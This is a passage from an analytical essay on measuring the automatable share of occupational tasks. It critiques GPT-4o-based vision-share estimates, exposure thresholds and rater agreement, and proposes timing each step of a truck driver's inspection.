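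Dentists show the same contrast, scoring high on Sartor and colleagues' index and near zero on Anthropic's. A convincing demonstration of a robot doing most of a dentist's physical work would show that Anthropic's rating was out of date. Sartor and colleagues' score concerns what robots might do if the technology fulfils its promise, so it is hard to think of a result today that would count against it. That score may still be useful for long-term planning, but it doesn't measure what robots can do now.

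Dated measurements can also reveal a trend. Anthropic estimates that robots gain the ability to do about 2% of the remaining physical work each year. For AI agents, Lund and colleagues point to the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many real remote-work tasks agents complete acceptably. When Mazeika and colleagues published it in 2025, leading agents completed only 2.5%. Researchers can run the same tasks on later agents to measure the change.

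For the truck driver, a checkable definition might be "the share of inspection time that a fixed camera and an image classifier on sale in December 2026 could take over, given clear pictures of each part". An analyst who expects firms to use a general model with a microphone can estimate a second share for that system and publish both.

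## Putting a number on the automatable share of one task

After choosing a task and specifying the technology, an analyst has to estimate how much of the task that technology could do. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, make a first estimate for each of their vision tasks. Five researchers then checked the estimates by hand against what they knew of the work and what seemed feasible.

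### Scoring a task with GPT-4o

For each task, GPT-4o receives the job, the O*NET task and the activity that goes with it. In the prompt, Li and colleagues tell it to take four steps:

1. Identify the visual decisions in the activity, such as whether there is enough washer fluid.
2. Give these decisions one joint importance score from 1 to 10.
3. List "alternative tasks", which use other cognitive or motor skills to achieve the same goal, and score the importance of each one.
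4. Divide the visual score by the sum of all the scores.

If V is the visual score and A₁, A₂ and so on are the scores of the alternative tasks, then

vision share = V ÷ (V + A₁ + A₂ + …)

The prompt contains three worked examples, so that GPT-4o has a model for its answers.

| Job and activity | Visual part (score) | Alternative tasks (scores) | Vision share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light truck driver: inspect motor vehicles | Checking 6 to 20 parts (8) | Listening to the engine (1), feeling the tyres (1) | 8/10 = 80% |
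| Zoologist: examine characteristics or behaviour of living organisms | Telling apart 20 to 500 species (10) | None | 100% |
| Secondary school teacher: assess educational performance of students | Grading diagrams and drawings (4) | Grading numerical answers (5), grading essays (3), entering grades (3) | 4/15 = 27% |

Because GPT-4o has to write down its reasoning, a reviewer who doubts a share can see which score to change. In the teacher's case, for example, typing grades into a computer arguably falls outside the activity because it doesn't assess anybody. Removing its three points would make the vision share 4/12, or 33%.

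The zoologist's 100% is also open to doubt. The activity covers behaviour as well as appearance, and zoologists often recognise birds and frogs by their calls. If GPT-4o listed listening as an alternative task with a score of 3, the share would fall to 10/13, or 77%. The example's task is also in the set that GPT-4o had to score. In the published results it has 260 classes, exactly halfway between the 20 and the 500 in the example, so GPT-4o probably copied the example.

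### Importance instead of time

The prompt yields a fraction of importance, although δ is meant to be a fraction of working time. Li and colleagues don't define importance in the prompt, so GPT-4o could base a score on how long a step takes, how often it comes up or how bad a mistake would be. Testing a van's brakes takes a few seconds, but missing a fault could kill someone, so a reasonable importance score for that step would greatly overstate its share of working time.

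*Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) draws the same distinction for whole tasks, noting that a very important task can be frequent or rare and can take any length of time. The two measures can give very different results for the teacher's marking. Suppose the teacher marks 30 pieces of work, spending one minute on the diagrams in each, one minute on the numerical answers and eight minutes on the essay, and then takes ten minutes to enter all the grades. The diagrams take 30 of the 310 minutes, so the vision share is about 10% instead of 27%.

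The error can also go the other way. If listening and feeling take only one minute of a 30-minute inspection, the truck driver's vision share is 97% instead of 80%. So no single correction factor would convert importance into shares of time.

Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people who knew the occupations and asked what percentage of their working time each vision task takes. If they had also asked how much of that time is spent looking, they could have estimated δ directly as a share of time, which is the right unit.

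### Parts of the work and other ways to do it

The term "alternative tasks" covers two different things. In the teacher example, it means the parts of the job that would remain even if a computer vision system graded every diagram, such as grading essays.

In the truck driver's example, the wording suggests that listening and touching are substitutes for looking. The prompt describes listening to the engine "without a visual inspection" and feeling the tyres "without relying on visual readings". Li and colleagues also tell GPT-4o to consider several ways of doing the activity without vision. If the driver listens only to find faults that a camera would also find, the camera makes listening unnecessary, and the time spent on it counts as automatable. If the same is true of feeling the tyres, the vision share is 100%.

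Elsewhere in their paper, Li and colleagues more plausibly treat listening and feeling as checks a driver may need to make in addition to looking. A camera can detect a flat tyre but may miss a slightly soft one, and an engine can sound wrong while looking fine. But GPT-4o had only the prompt to go by, and the two readings require different calculations. An analyst can tell which reading applies by asking whether the worker would still do the step if the technology had already done all of its part. If so, the step belongs to the non-automatable share.

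### How much one extra step changes the result

The share depends heavily on which non-visual steps GPT-4o lists. The O*NET sentence about the truck driver mentions brakes, which a driver tests partly by pressing the pedal. If GPT-4o added this as an alternative task with an importance of 4, the vision share would fall from 8/10 (80%) to 8/14 (57%). The driver's work would be the same, but the automatable part of a 30-minute inspection would shrink from 24 minutes to about 17.

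The formula also gives all the visual decisions one combined score of at most 10, whether there are 6 or 20, but adds separate points for each alternative task. If GPT-4o split "feeling the tyres" into feeling the front tyres and feeling the back tyres, with one point each, the vision share would drop to 8/11, or 73%. Splitting the visual checks in the same way would not change the share.

Whole-number scores also rule out any share between about 91% and 100%. The highest share below 100% is 10/11, which occurs when vision gets the maximum score of 10 and a single alternative task scores 1. If a task's true vision share is 95%, GPT-4o has to either round it down to 91% or leave out the non-visual step, which makes the share 100%.

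Finally, the truck driver's ten points leave out maintenance, which the O*NET sentence includes. If maintenance takes as long as inspection, the vision share of the whole task is half of 80%, or 40%.

### A field missing from the prompt

The prompt also contains a clear mistake. Li and colleagues first tell GPT-4o to return exactly six fields, including the vision share, and the answer template has all six. But in the closing instructions they ask for exactly five, omitting the vision share. A model that followed the closing instructions would not return the vision share, though the reviewers could still work it out if GPT-4o had included the importance scores in its reasoning.

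It is hard to tell whether this affected the results. In their step-by-step account of the calculations, Li and colleagues list only the number of visual subtasks and the number of classes from GPT-4o's output. They calculate the benefit of automation from the number of employees, their wages and the fraction of time they spend on the task, with no separate term for the vision share.

The airport screeners' record-keeping raises the same doubt, because vision systems take over nearly all of the 2.79% of working time listed for it. Either GPT-4o gave this task a vision share of nearly 100%, or the calculation left the share out. The 2.79% could conceivably exclude the non-visual part already, but then record-keeping would probably take far more of a screener's day than any of the other seven vision tasks, which take 2% to 4% each.

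Anyone who reuses the method can easily correct the closing instructions. It would also be worth checking that δ appears in the final formula.

### Getting minutes from workers, observers or models

The most direct alternative is to ask workers how many minutes they spend on each part of a task. They know which steps the O*NET sentence leaves out, and a survey can reach many workplaces at modest cost. The question has to be concrete, such as "In your last inspection, how many minutes did you spend looking at parts of the van?" But people may not remember short, habitual steps well. A driver who listens to the engine while checking the lights may also struggle to say which minutes were spent looking.

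Observers with a stopwatch or a video recording don't have to rely on workers' memories, and they can see steps that workers no longer notice, such as walking round the van or opening the bonnet. Observation is expensive, though perhaps less so than it sounds. Ten half-hour observations of each of the 420 vision tasks would take 2,100 hours, or about a year of one person's work, plus travel. Some tasks are too rare or too private to observe, and people may work differently when timed. An observer also cannot always tell whether a driver who is standing still is looking or listening.

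A language model can estimate minutes too. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* uses one to estimate how long a single instance of a task takes, for the more than 19,000 tasks in O*NET, and combines this with how often workers do the task. The same approach would work for the steps within a task:

share of step k = (f_k × d_k) ÷ Σ (f_j × d_j)

The sum runs over all the steps, where f_k is how often a step occurs and d_k is how long it takes each time. This would take little more effort than Li and colleagues' prompt and would produce a share in the right unit. The model would still be guessing the durations, but timing a few inspections could show whether the guesses were badly wrong, and an importance score can't be checked that way.

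Counting subtasks is even simpler, because the analyst doesn't need to know how long each one takes. The vision share is the number of visual subtasks divided by the total number. This can work well when the steps all take about the same time, as when a worker makes a fixed series of quick checks on every item on a production line. It works less well for the truck driver. If the analyst lists 6 visual checks and 2 other subtasks, the vision share is 6/8, or 75%. Dividing the same looking into 20 checks raises it to 20/22, or 91%.

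### Rating the time saved

Studies of language models usually skip the split into parts and rate how much faster a worker could do the whole task. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could cut the time for a task by at least half, with no loss of quality. In the version of their measure that takes extra software into account, a task can get three scores:

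- **1** if a language model could halve the time on its own.
- **0.5** if it could do so only with additional software built around it.
- **0** if it could not halve the time either way.

The 0.5 is a lower weight for tasks where somebody would first have to build more software. It doesn't mean that a language model could do half of the task or save a quarter of the time. About 15% of US tasks pass the threshold with a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% pass with the extra software.

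Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because annotators could easily understand it, and partly because they expected real savings to be smaller than the annotators' estimates, which was a reason to set it high. A threshold is sensible for a quick survey of thousands of tasks, since it is easier to judge whether a model would halve the time a task takes than to estimate what percentage of the task it could do. However, a task on which a model saves 45% of the time gets the same score as one on which it saves nothing.

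Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used finer bands. They had GPT-4 rate the time that a text-only language model could save on each O*NET task:

| Band | Time saved | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 10% | Performing surgery |
| 1 | Over 10%, up to 25% | Scientific experiments, with help on documenting protocols |
| 2 | Over 25%, up to 50% | First drafts of reports that need an expert to finish them |
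| 3 | Over 50%, up to 75% | Standard documentation and code for common functions |
| 4 | Over 75% | Drafting emails and summarising documents |

Mertens and colleagues only needed to find tasks worth testing on real models and showing to workers, so they kept every task above 10%. That left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks, or 62.6%. The lower cut-off explains part of the difference from Eloundou and colleagues' 15%, but the technology had also changed since early 2023. In the later prompt, they told GPT-4 to assume the most powerful language model and to consider developments that might reach the market within one or two years.

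Bands make the uncertainty visible, and a rater can choose one without knowing whether the saving is 37% or 41%. But a band for time saved measures δ × r, not the automatable share directly, so two tasks with time savings of 40% both belong in band 2, even if one has twice the automatable share of the other.

Since r can't exceed 1, the time saved gives a lower limit for δ. If a rater is right that a system would save at least half the time, at least half of the task must be automatable. A low band is compatible with either a small or a large δ, because today's systems may be too inaccurate to save much time on the automatable part.

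Another rating in the same study comes closer to δ. For each O*NET task, GPT-5 wrote short exercises that a language model could answer in text. It also rated how much of the task each exercise covered, in six bands from 0–10% to 90–100%. In one example from the prompt, a home health aide helps clients wash, eat and dress. Writing a procedure for helping clients eat covers 0–10% of this work, because the aide has to help them in person. Drafting a user manual from a list of features covers 90–100% of a technical writer's task.

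Mertens and colleagues used these ratings to pick suitable exercises, but a rater could also use the same question to get a rough automatable share, by estimating how much of the task's time is spent on work that a language model can do and picking the matching band. For computer vision, the truck driver's 80% would become "75–90%", which is probably as precise as a judgement based on one sentence can be.

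### Why an average of threshold scores is not an automatable share

Researchers often average threshold scores over the tasks in an occupation. The result is a number between 0 and 1, and it is tempting to read it as the fraction of the work that AI could do. Here are two invented occupations, each with four tasks of equal length:

| Occupation | Time saved on each task | Average score with a 50% threshold | Average time saved |
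|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45%, 45%, 45%, 45% | 0 | 45% |
| B | 55%, 55%, 0%, 0% | 0.5 | 27.5% |

Occupation A scores zero, although a language model would save its workers far more time than it would save workers in occupation B. A threshold of 10% would correctly rank A above B, but it would give A a score of 1, which implies that a model could do all of its work. With the five bands, the average saving is between 25% and 50% for A and between 25% and 42.5% for B. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from them which occupation saves more time, but A no longer scores zero.

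In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) average existing exposure scores over groups of occupations. They describe these scores as the share of an occupation's tasks that language models could affect. The averages range from 0.069 for construction and extraction to 0.741 for computer and mathematical work. They use the scores to compare unemployment between more and less exposed groups, which requires a sensible ordering of occupations but no estimate of working time.

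A reader who took the 0.741 to mean that AI could do 74% of computer and mathematical work would be going well beyond the data. Assume that the scores are plain averages of zeros and ones, that the threshold is 50% and that all tasks take equally long. Each exposed task then saves between 50% and 100% of its time, and each unexposed task saves anything from nothing to just under 50%. If x is the average score, the average time saved lies between

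0.5x and 0.5 + 0.5x

This gives a range of 37% to 87% for computer and mathematical work and 3% to 53% for construction. These ranges overlap. AI presumably saves close to nothing on most unexposed construction tasks, such as laying bricks, so the true figure for construction is probably near the bottom of its range. But that conclusion relies on knowledge of bricklaying, because a task scored zero could still have a saving of 49%.

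The same problem affects the 62.6% of tasks that pass Mertens and colleagues' 10% threshold. If all tasks took equally long, average time savings could still be anywhere from 6% to 66%. All these ranges refer to time saved, so the automatable shares could be even higher.

Some raters break a task into subtasks but then give the whole task a single label instead of estimating an automatable share. *Who Counts as Exposed* (2026) reproduces explanations in which a language model does this. For a pest control worker's task of recording working hours, the model lists subtasks such as logging in to a time-tracking system and entering descriptions of the work. It then labels the whole task based on its expectation that AI would save more than half the time. In another explanation, the label depends on the longest step, coding and refactoring. If the model had also estimated the minutes each subtask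 takes, the same breakdown could have yielded an automatable share.

### A procedure for one task

An analyst who wants a usable number for a single task can combine the better parts of these methods:

1. List every step in the O*NET sentence, including steps that the activity leaves out. Write down what the worker does, such as "press the tyres", instead of a vague verb like "inspect".
2. Time each step on several occasions, or ask several workers for minutes. If a step doesn't happen every time, multiply its length by how often it occurs.
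3. Assign each step to the stated technology or to a person. Mark it as unclear if nobody knows whether the technology could do it.
4. Divide the time in the technology's steps by the total time to get the low estimate. Add the unclear steps to get the high estimate.
5. Report both estimates, together with the technology, the date and the steps included.

The truck driver's inspection and maintenance task might break down like this for a camera with an image classifier. The times are invented. Topping up fluids and changing bulbs takes 12 minutes but is needed only every second time the task is done, so it counts as 6 minutes.

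| Step | Average minutes | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| Look over the tyres, lights and bodywork | 9 | Camera |
| Read the oil and washer fluid levels | 3 | Unclear |
| Open the bonnet and pull out the dipstick | 2 | Person |
| Listen to the engine | 2 | Person |
| Press the tyres and test the brakes | 3 | Person |
| Top up fluids and change bulbs | 6 | Person |
| **Total** | **25** | |

The low estimate is 9/25, or 36%, and the high estimate is 12/25, or 48%. Leaving out the maintenance, as Li and colleagues do, reduces the total to 19 minutes and raises the range to 47% to 63%. Both ranges are below 80%, mainly because the list includes opening the bonnet and testing the brakes, which are missing from the original example.

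If the timings vary a lot between drivers, the range should be wider. The analyst can narrow it by testing the classifier on photographs of dipsticks and washer tanks to find out whether the three unclear minutes can be automated with the camera.

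## Choosing who judges the share and testing whether judges agree

Few people have all the knowledge needed to produce the range of 36% to 48% for the truck driver's task. Drivers know how long it takes to open the bonnet, and engineers know, or can find out, whether a camera can read a dipstick. An analyst therefore has to decide whose judgement to use for each part of the estimate.

| Rater | Usually knows | Often doesn't know |
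|---|---|---|
| Worker | Which steps the task involves and roughly how long they take | What current AI systems can do |
| AI expert | What current systems can do and where they fail | Steps that the written description leaves out |
| Researcher | How the study defines the share | The job, except from reading about it |
| Language model | Something about nearly every occupation, from text | What happens in a particular workplace, and recent advances in AI |

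### People who know the work

Li and colleagues recruited their 3,778 respondents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Respondents had to be adults in the US with at least two years of work experience. Each chose a familiar occupation from a list of 263 and confirmed before each task that they were familiar with it too. A trial run in July 2023 produced 451 of the responses, and the main survey that November produced the rest. Each of the 461 tasks received at least five answers and ten on average, so respondents averaged little more than one task each.

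Requiring judges to be familiar with a job is less strict than requiring them to do it. A supervisor or a former driver could pass the screening, and the former driver might base their answers on a much older van.

Li and colleagues also checked the answers for consistency by asking for the typical error rate of workers on the task, the worst acceptable rate and the rate for somebody guessing blindfolded. They dropped people whose typical rate was higher than either of the other two, as well as people who finished suspiciously fast. These checks remove careless answers, but a mistaken answer can pass. Suppose four people say that drivers get an inspection wrong 2% of the time, and a fifth says 40%, with 45% as the worst acceptable rate and 50% for guessing. All five pass, and the average typical rate is 9.6%. Li and colleagues use averages to set the accuracy required of the AI system, so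 the fifth answer would lower it from 98% to about 90%. Using the median would keep it at 98%.

The survey covered error rates, the number of classes (the possible answers to each visual decision), how often people do the task, how much of their time it takes, and whether anyone already records the images. It didn't cover the vision share. For the number of classes, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o's estimates even though they had also asked respondents for this number. Comparing the two sets of estimates would be an easy test of GPT-4o.

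But respondents may have found that question hard, since an airport screener can recognise a dangerous bag without having sorted bags into categories. Workers can probably better answer questions about things they notice on the job, such as how many minutes they spend looking at the screen.

### People who know the technology

Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate started from 70 occupations that a small group had labelled by hand. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked three much larger groups to classify each of the same 70 occupations as at risk of automation in the next two decades or not. Two groups were robotics and AI researchers, most of whom had published at selective conferences. The third was readers of The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics.

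| Group | People | Average number at risk, out of 70 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 10.1 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 10.8 |
| Readers | 473 | 36.5 | 10.9 |
| Frey and Osborne's labels | – | 37 | – |

Both groups of experts put fewer occupations at risk than the readers did, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. But individual experts differed from one another much more than the groups did. Among AI experts, one standard deviation either side of the average ran from 20 to 42 occupations. With 200 experts, these differences largely cancel out and the standard error of the average is about 0.8 occupations, but with a panel of five it would be nearly 5.

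The readers' median was 37, the same number as in the original labels. This is weaker support for the labels than it seems, because two people who each pick 37 occupations out of 70 may have as few as four in common and disagree on the other 66. To find out whether people agree, an analyst has to compare their answers for each occupation.

The way Walsh ran the survey may also have influenced the totals. The survey listed 70 occupations across seven questions, each with five from the risky end of Frey and Osborne's ranking and five from the safe end. Anyone who sensed this pattern might have drifted towards an even split, or 35 out of 70. The readers also came to the survey through an article that discussed Frey and Osborne's report, which may have pulled them towards the report's conclusions.

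People who expected computers to take longer to match humans at most professions also put fewer occupations at risk. The median year by which respondents gave this an even chance was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the robotics experts and 2039 among the readers. A rating of restaurant servers, for example, therefore partly reflects the rater's expectations about AI progress in general. Asking about a particular camera and classifier that are already on sale should reduce this effect, because raters wouldn't have to forecast. It would also make their answers easier to check. Walsh's two-decade forecast period runs until 2037, so we can't yet say whether the experts' caution made them more accurate.

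### When workers and experts rate the same tasks

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, collected ratings from workers and AI experts between January and May 2025. They recruited workers through Prolific, the freelancing site Upwork and LinkedIn, and kept the 1,500 whose occupations had at least ten respondents. The workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview and then rated tasks on five-point scales. The 52 AI experts rated the same tasks, with at least two experts for each. The study covers 844 tasks that people can do on a computer, across 104 occupations.

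One of the scales measures human involvement. At level 1 an AI agent handles the task alone, and at level 5 it can't function without continuous human involvement. The workers' most common rating matched the experts' for 26.9% of tasks, not much better than the 20% expected if both picked among the five levels at random. This comparison treats a difference of one level the same as a difference of four. The workers chose more human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks and less for the remaining quarter.

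What the two groups disagree about is less clear. Shao and colleagues interpret the ratings as the level of involvement workers want, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which sounds more like a question about what AI can do. Editors were the only occupation to mostly choose level 5. They may want to keep control of the text, or they may think AI edits badly. They may also know about parts of editing that the experts overlooked.

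In the same study, workers' wish to have a task automated had a correlation of only 0.17 with experts' ratings of whether AI can do it. The two groups were answering different questions, so the low correlation doesn't show that they disagree. An illustrator, for example, may not want AI to draw even if it draws well.

Workers also have a stake in the answers. They were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or tasks where they worried about losing their jobs. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some may have held back honest answers for fear of job loss or surveillance. This is another reason to ask workers how many minutes they spend on each part of a task. A driver worried about being replaced could exaggerate the time spent listening to the engine, but an observer with a stopwatch could check it.

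### What an agreement figure means

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of tasks on which two raters give the same answer. It can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In this invented example, two pairs of raters each judge whether 100 tasks are mostly visual:

| | Few visual tasks | Half the tasks visual |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 2 | 42 |
| Only rater A says yes | 8 | 8 |
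| Only rater B says yes | 8 | 8 |
| Both say no | 82 | 42 |
| **Percentage agreement** | **84%** | **84%** |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.11** | **0.68** |

In the left-hand column, each rater says yes to 10 tasks. If they had picked those tasks at random, both would say yes 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would say no 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% of tasks without knowing anything. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get beyond this:

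kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The raters agree 84% of the time on both the left and the right. On the left, they agree on hardly any of the visual tasks, and their kappa is 0.11. On the right, 84% agreement is a respectable result.

In the search through O*NET, only about 2% of the tasks were listed as vision tasks. Two people who each picked 2% of the tasks at random would agree on 96% of all the tasks.

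Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, and it can count a near miss as less serious than a wide one:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Shao and colleagues report an alpha of 0.539 for their experts' ratings of what AI can do, and 0.511 for their ratings of human involvement. The experts therefore disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Shao and colleagues arranged extra reviews to bring the ratings of each task closer together, so the experts' initial opinions may have differed even more. If specialists agree only moderately on a five-point scale, we should have little confidence in a single rater's estimate that a vision share is exactly 80%.

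Vision shares are percentages, which researchers often compare by correlation, but correlation ignores differences in level. If one rater gives three tasks shares of 80%, 60% and 40%, and another gives them 40%, 30% and 20%, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the second rater thinks half as much of the work is automatable. Researchers should report the average difference, here 30 percentage points, alongside the correlation.

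### Researchers checking a model's answers

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate the vision shares and had five researchers review the estimates. In describing their method, they don't report how closely the reviewers agreed or how the resulting shares were distributed. They also don't say whether all five reviewers scored every task or divided the list, or how often they changed GPT-4o's number.

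A reviewer is also more likely to accept a number than to arrive at the same number independently. A researcher who sees 80% for the truck driver's inspection only has to decide whether 80% sounds reasonable, and might have accepted 60% or 90% just as readily. If five people accept the same suggested number, they may agree mostly because they all saw it.

At least one odd value remained after the review. Airport screeners watch for dangerous people whose pictures are posted at the checkpoint. The published results give this task a single class, but a visual decision needs at least two, in this case "match" and "no match". A mistake in a vision share would be harder to spot because any value from 0% to 100% looks possible.

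### Language models as raters

Language models can rate every task in O*NET under the same instructions, which would be very expensive with people. *Who Counts as Exposed* tests how much the choice of model matters by giving seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) identical prompts for each of 18,796 tasks. The models rated each task on Eloundou and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, which is based on whether AI could halve the time a task takes.

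The average score was 0.205 for the lowest-scoring model and between 0.288 and 0.369 for the other six. Only the model changed, so a researcher who chose the highest-scoring model would report 80% more exposure than one who chose the lowest.

The prompt also made a large difference. One version added news and research excerpts, survey data about the occupation, and instructions to split the task into subtasks and find the one that takes the most time. This lowered the average score across the seven models from 0.465 to 0.311, and the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. The experiment tested the three additions only together, so it can't show which of them caused the drop.

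Even with the labels fixed, the result depends on how much credit to give tasks whose time AI could halve only with extra software or image capabilities. Using GPT-4's labels from 2023, *Who Counts as Exposed* puts 5.5 million workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 if these tasks get no credit, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. It argues that no data can settle how much credit is right. This is less of a problem for an automatable share because the analyst has to state first which technology the estimate covers. The work that the extra software can do counts in full if the definition includes that software, and not at all otherwise.

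The models were more reliable at ranking tasks than at setting the overall level. The combined scores separated tasks for which people use Anthropic's model Claude from the rest about equally well with both prompts. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, they reached 0.813 with the short prompt and 0.797 with the longer one, even though the average score was a third lower with the longer prompt. An analyst who only wants to find the most exposed tasks could use either prompt. A vision share is a level, so a shift like this can change it even when the ranking stays nearly the same.

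Comparisons with human raters are scarcer. Garg and colleagues compared their language model's ratings with those published by Eloundou and colleagues. The correlation was 0.752 with human ratings of 98 tasks and 0.542 with GPT-4's ratings of 18,739 tasks. The 98 tasks may be easier to rate, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the newer model's ratings agree more with people's than with GPT-4's. With so few tasks, the 0.752 also has a margin of error of roughly 0.65 to 0.83. The correlation could also be high even if the model scored every task much higher or lower than people did.

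*Who Counts as Exposed* asked four people and three other language models to settle cases where its labels differed from the older ones. It doesn't use the results as evidence, because it had picked tasks on which its own labels had a visible advantage. It also ran each model only once per task. The easiest agreement test would be to run a sample of tasks several times and measure how often a model gives different answers to the same task.

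### Why raters can agree and still be wrong

Garg and colleagues point out that agreement between models or prompts can come from shared errors. Three of the seven models in *Who Counts as Exposed* are Qwen models or build on them, so they may well share some mistakes. All seven are also fairly small, and they judged what much larger systems can do.

All seven models agreed that AI could not halve the time for 46 tasks, yet people use Claude for them, according to Anthropic's data. One example is interviewing people and keeping track of their responses, which statistical assistants do. The models may be right about some of the 46, since Claude may help with a task without halving the time, but a unanimous zero doesn't mean that AI is of no use.

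Adding raters reduces only the errors that they don't share. If every rater is off by a shared error b, and their individual errors vary around it with a standard deviation of s, the typical error of the average of n raters is

√(b² + s² ÷ n)

If b is 15 percentage points and s is 10, one rater is typically off by 18 points, the average of five raters by 15.7, and the average of fifty by 15.1. Going from five raters to fifty reduces the typical error by only 0.6 points, although the average of fifty would look very precise.

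Raters are likely to make the same errors when they all work from the same short description. The O*NET sentence about inspecting a van doesn't mention opening the bonnet, so raters who have only that sentence will tend to leave this step out and overestimate the vision share.

One way to catch such errors is to check whether the most extreme results make sense. *From Occupations to Tasks* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example. Five experts labelled about 13,000 tasks from American, European and Australian lists as fully automatable, partly automatable or unlikely to be automated, and each label needed at least four votes. Xu and colleagues then trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, to predict these labels for the coming decade, and applied it to 19,530 O*NET tasks.

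The classifier labelled every task of dishwashers and pile-driver operators as fully automatable, and 75% of the tasks of financial sales agents as unlikely to be automated. But restaurants have had dishwashing machines for decades, and people still scrape the plates, load the racks, put away the glasses and clean the kitchen. Robots may take over some of this work, but it is hard to believe they could do all of it everywhere within ten years.

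The wording of the tasks probably explains some of this. Xu and colleagues found that phrases such as "machinery operate" and "trucks load" were typical of the fully automatable group. A short description makes washing dishes sound routine because it leaves out the greasy pans and wine glasses. The experts may have mislabelled such tasks, or the classifier may have generalised wrongly from their labels. Checking the experts' labels for kitchen work would show which happened.

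The classifier's main test couldn't have revealed the problem, because it measured how well the classifier predicted the experts' labels. The classifier scored about 0.79 out of 1, but if the experts were wrong about dishwashers, a classifier that repeated their error would have scored higher. Xu and colleagues also consider their overall result, that 25.1% of occupations are at substantial risk, reasonable because it lies between Frey and Osborne's 47% and the 9% from Arntz and colleagues. That doesn't make the result more likely to be right, because those two studies counted workers whose whole jobs scored above a threshold, while Xu and colleagues counted occupations with more than half of their tasks in the fully automatable group.

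### Collecting ratings and keeping the disagreement

An analyst can avoid many of these problems by asking each group only about what it knows. For the truck driver, several drivers could estimate or record the minutes for each step. Three engineers could then judge, step by step, whether the stated camera and classifier can do it. With the invented times from earlier, their answers might look like this:

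| Step | Average minutes | Engineers who say the camera can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Look over the tyres, lights and bodywork | 9 | 3 of 3 |
| Read the oil and washer fluid levels | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Everything else | 13 | 0 of 3 |

Counting only the steps that all three engineers accept gives the low estimate of 36%, and counting every step that at least one accepts gives the high estimate of 48%. The drivers' disagreement can widen the range. If their estimates for looking over the van run from 7 to 11 minutes and the other times stay the same, the vision share could be anywhere from 30% (7/23) to 52% (14/27).

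The engineers should score blind, writing down their answers before they see anyone else's, including a language model's. They can discuss the difficult steps afterwards, but the analyst should calculate agreement from the original answers. Otherwise one persuasive colleague can sway the others, and their agreement will look like three independent judgments.

Blind scoring is practical even for a large study. If five people each spent five minutes on each of the 420 vision tasks, the scoring would take 175 hours in total, a little over a month of one person's work. If that is too much, they could score 60 tasks in 25 hours and use the results to check a language model's estimates for the rest. The 60 should be a random sample, since picking tasks for being clear or interesting would make agreement look better than it is. *Who Counts as Exposed* proposes a similar test, in which people with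 experience of the occupations would label randomly chosen tasks that existing measures disagree on.

The analyst should also publish every individual rating so that other researchers can calculate whichever agreement measure they prefer and see which tasks the raters disagreed on. The analyst should write better task descriptions if a few vague O*NET sentences caused a low kappa, and test the classifier on real photographs if the raters disagreed about what it can do.

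Later calculations should use the whole range of estimates. With a substitution ratio of 0.5, a vision share of 30% to 52% means the camera would save 15% to 26% of the driver's time on the task. If the analyst passes on only the midpoint of 41%, the saving becomes 20.5%, and people who use that figure can't tell that the engineers disagreed about the dipstick.

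## Checking whether the two parts of a task can be separated

A camera can save the truck driver 15% to 26% of the time on the task only if the firm can separate out the visual checks and leave the rest of the task unchanged. The cost equation from Li and colleagues assumes it can. The equation reduces the time for visual checks, keeps the time for listening and touching the same, and adds the two. It leaves out the time the driver spends photographing the van or checking the camera's results.

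Gong and Png (2023) point out in *Automation Enables Specialization* that most earlier research implicitly treats the productivity of separate tasks as additive. This assumption sometimes holds. If a worker sorts parts by eye in the morning and packs them in the afternoon, a camera could take over the sorting without affecting the packing. But many tasks are harder to separate, so an analyst has to check each one.

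### Do the parts come apart?

Parts that a worker does one after the other are usually easy to separate, while parts that overlap are not. Take the 30-minute inspection with 24 minutes of looking. If the driver also listens to the engine during five of those 24 minutes, the five minutes remain when the camera takes over the looking. If another four minutes are really spent walking round the van, which the driver still has to do to press the tyres, they remain too. The camera then frees 15 minutes, or 50% of the inspection instead of 80%. In general:

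time freed = time for the whole task now − time for the rest when done alone

An analyst can measure this directly by asking a few drivers to do the inspection without the visual checks and timing them.

Looking may also guide the worker's hands. A driver changing a bulb looks at the socket throughout, and would still need to with a camera on the wall. One test is to imagine that the system's answer is already on a screen and ask whether the worker would still have to look. The driver may no longer have to look at the tyres to check their wear, but would still have to look at the socket to fit the bulb. Looking at the socket therefore belongs in the non-automatable share unless the stated technology includes a robot that can fit the bulb.

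The time saved also depends on how the driver checks the result. A driver who has to sign for the condition of the van may want to see the tyres anyway. If the only way to check the camera's result is to repeat the inspection, the camera saves no time, however accurate it is. It saves much more time if the driver only has to look at the two or three photographs that the system has flagged, but then nobody catches the faults that the system missed.

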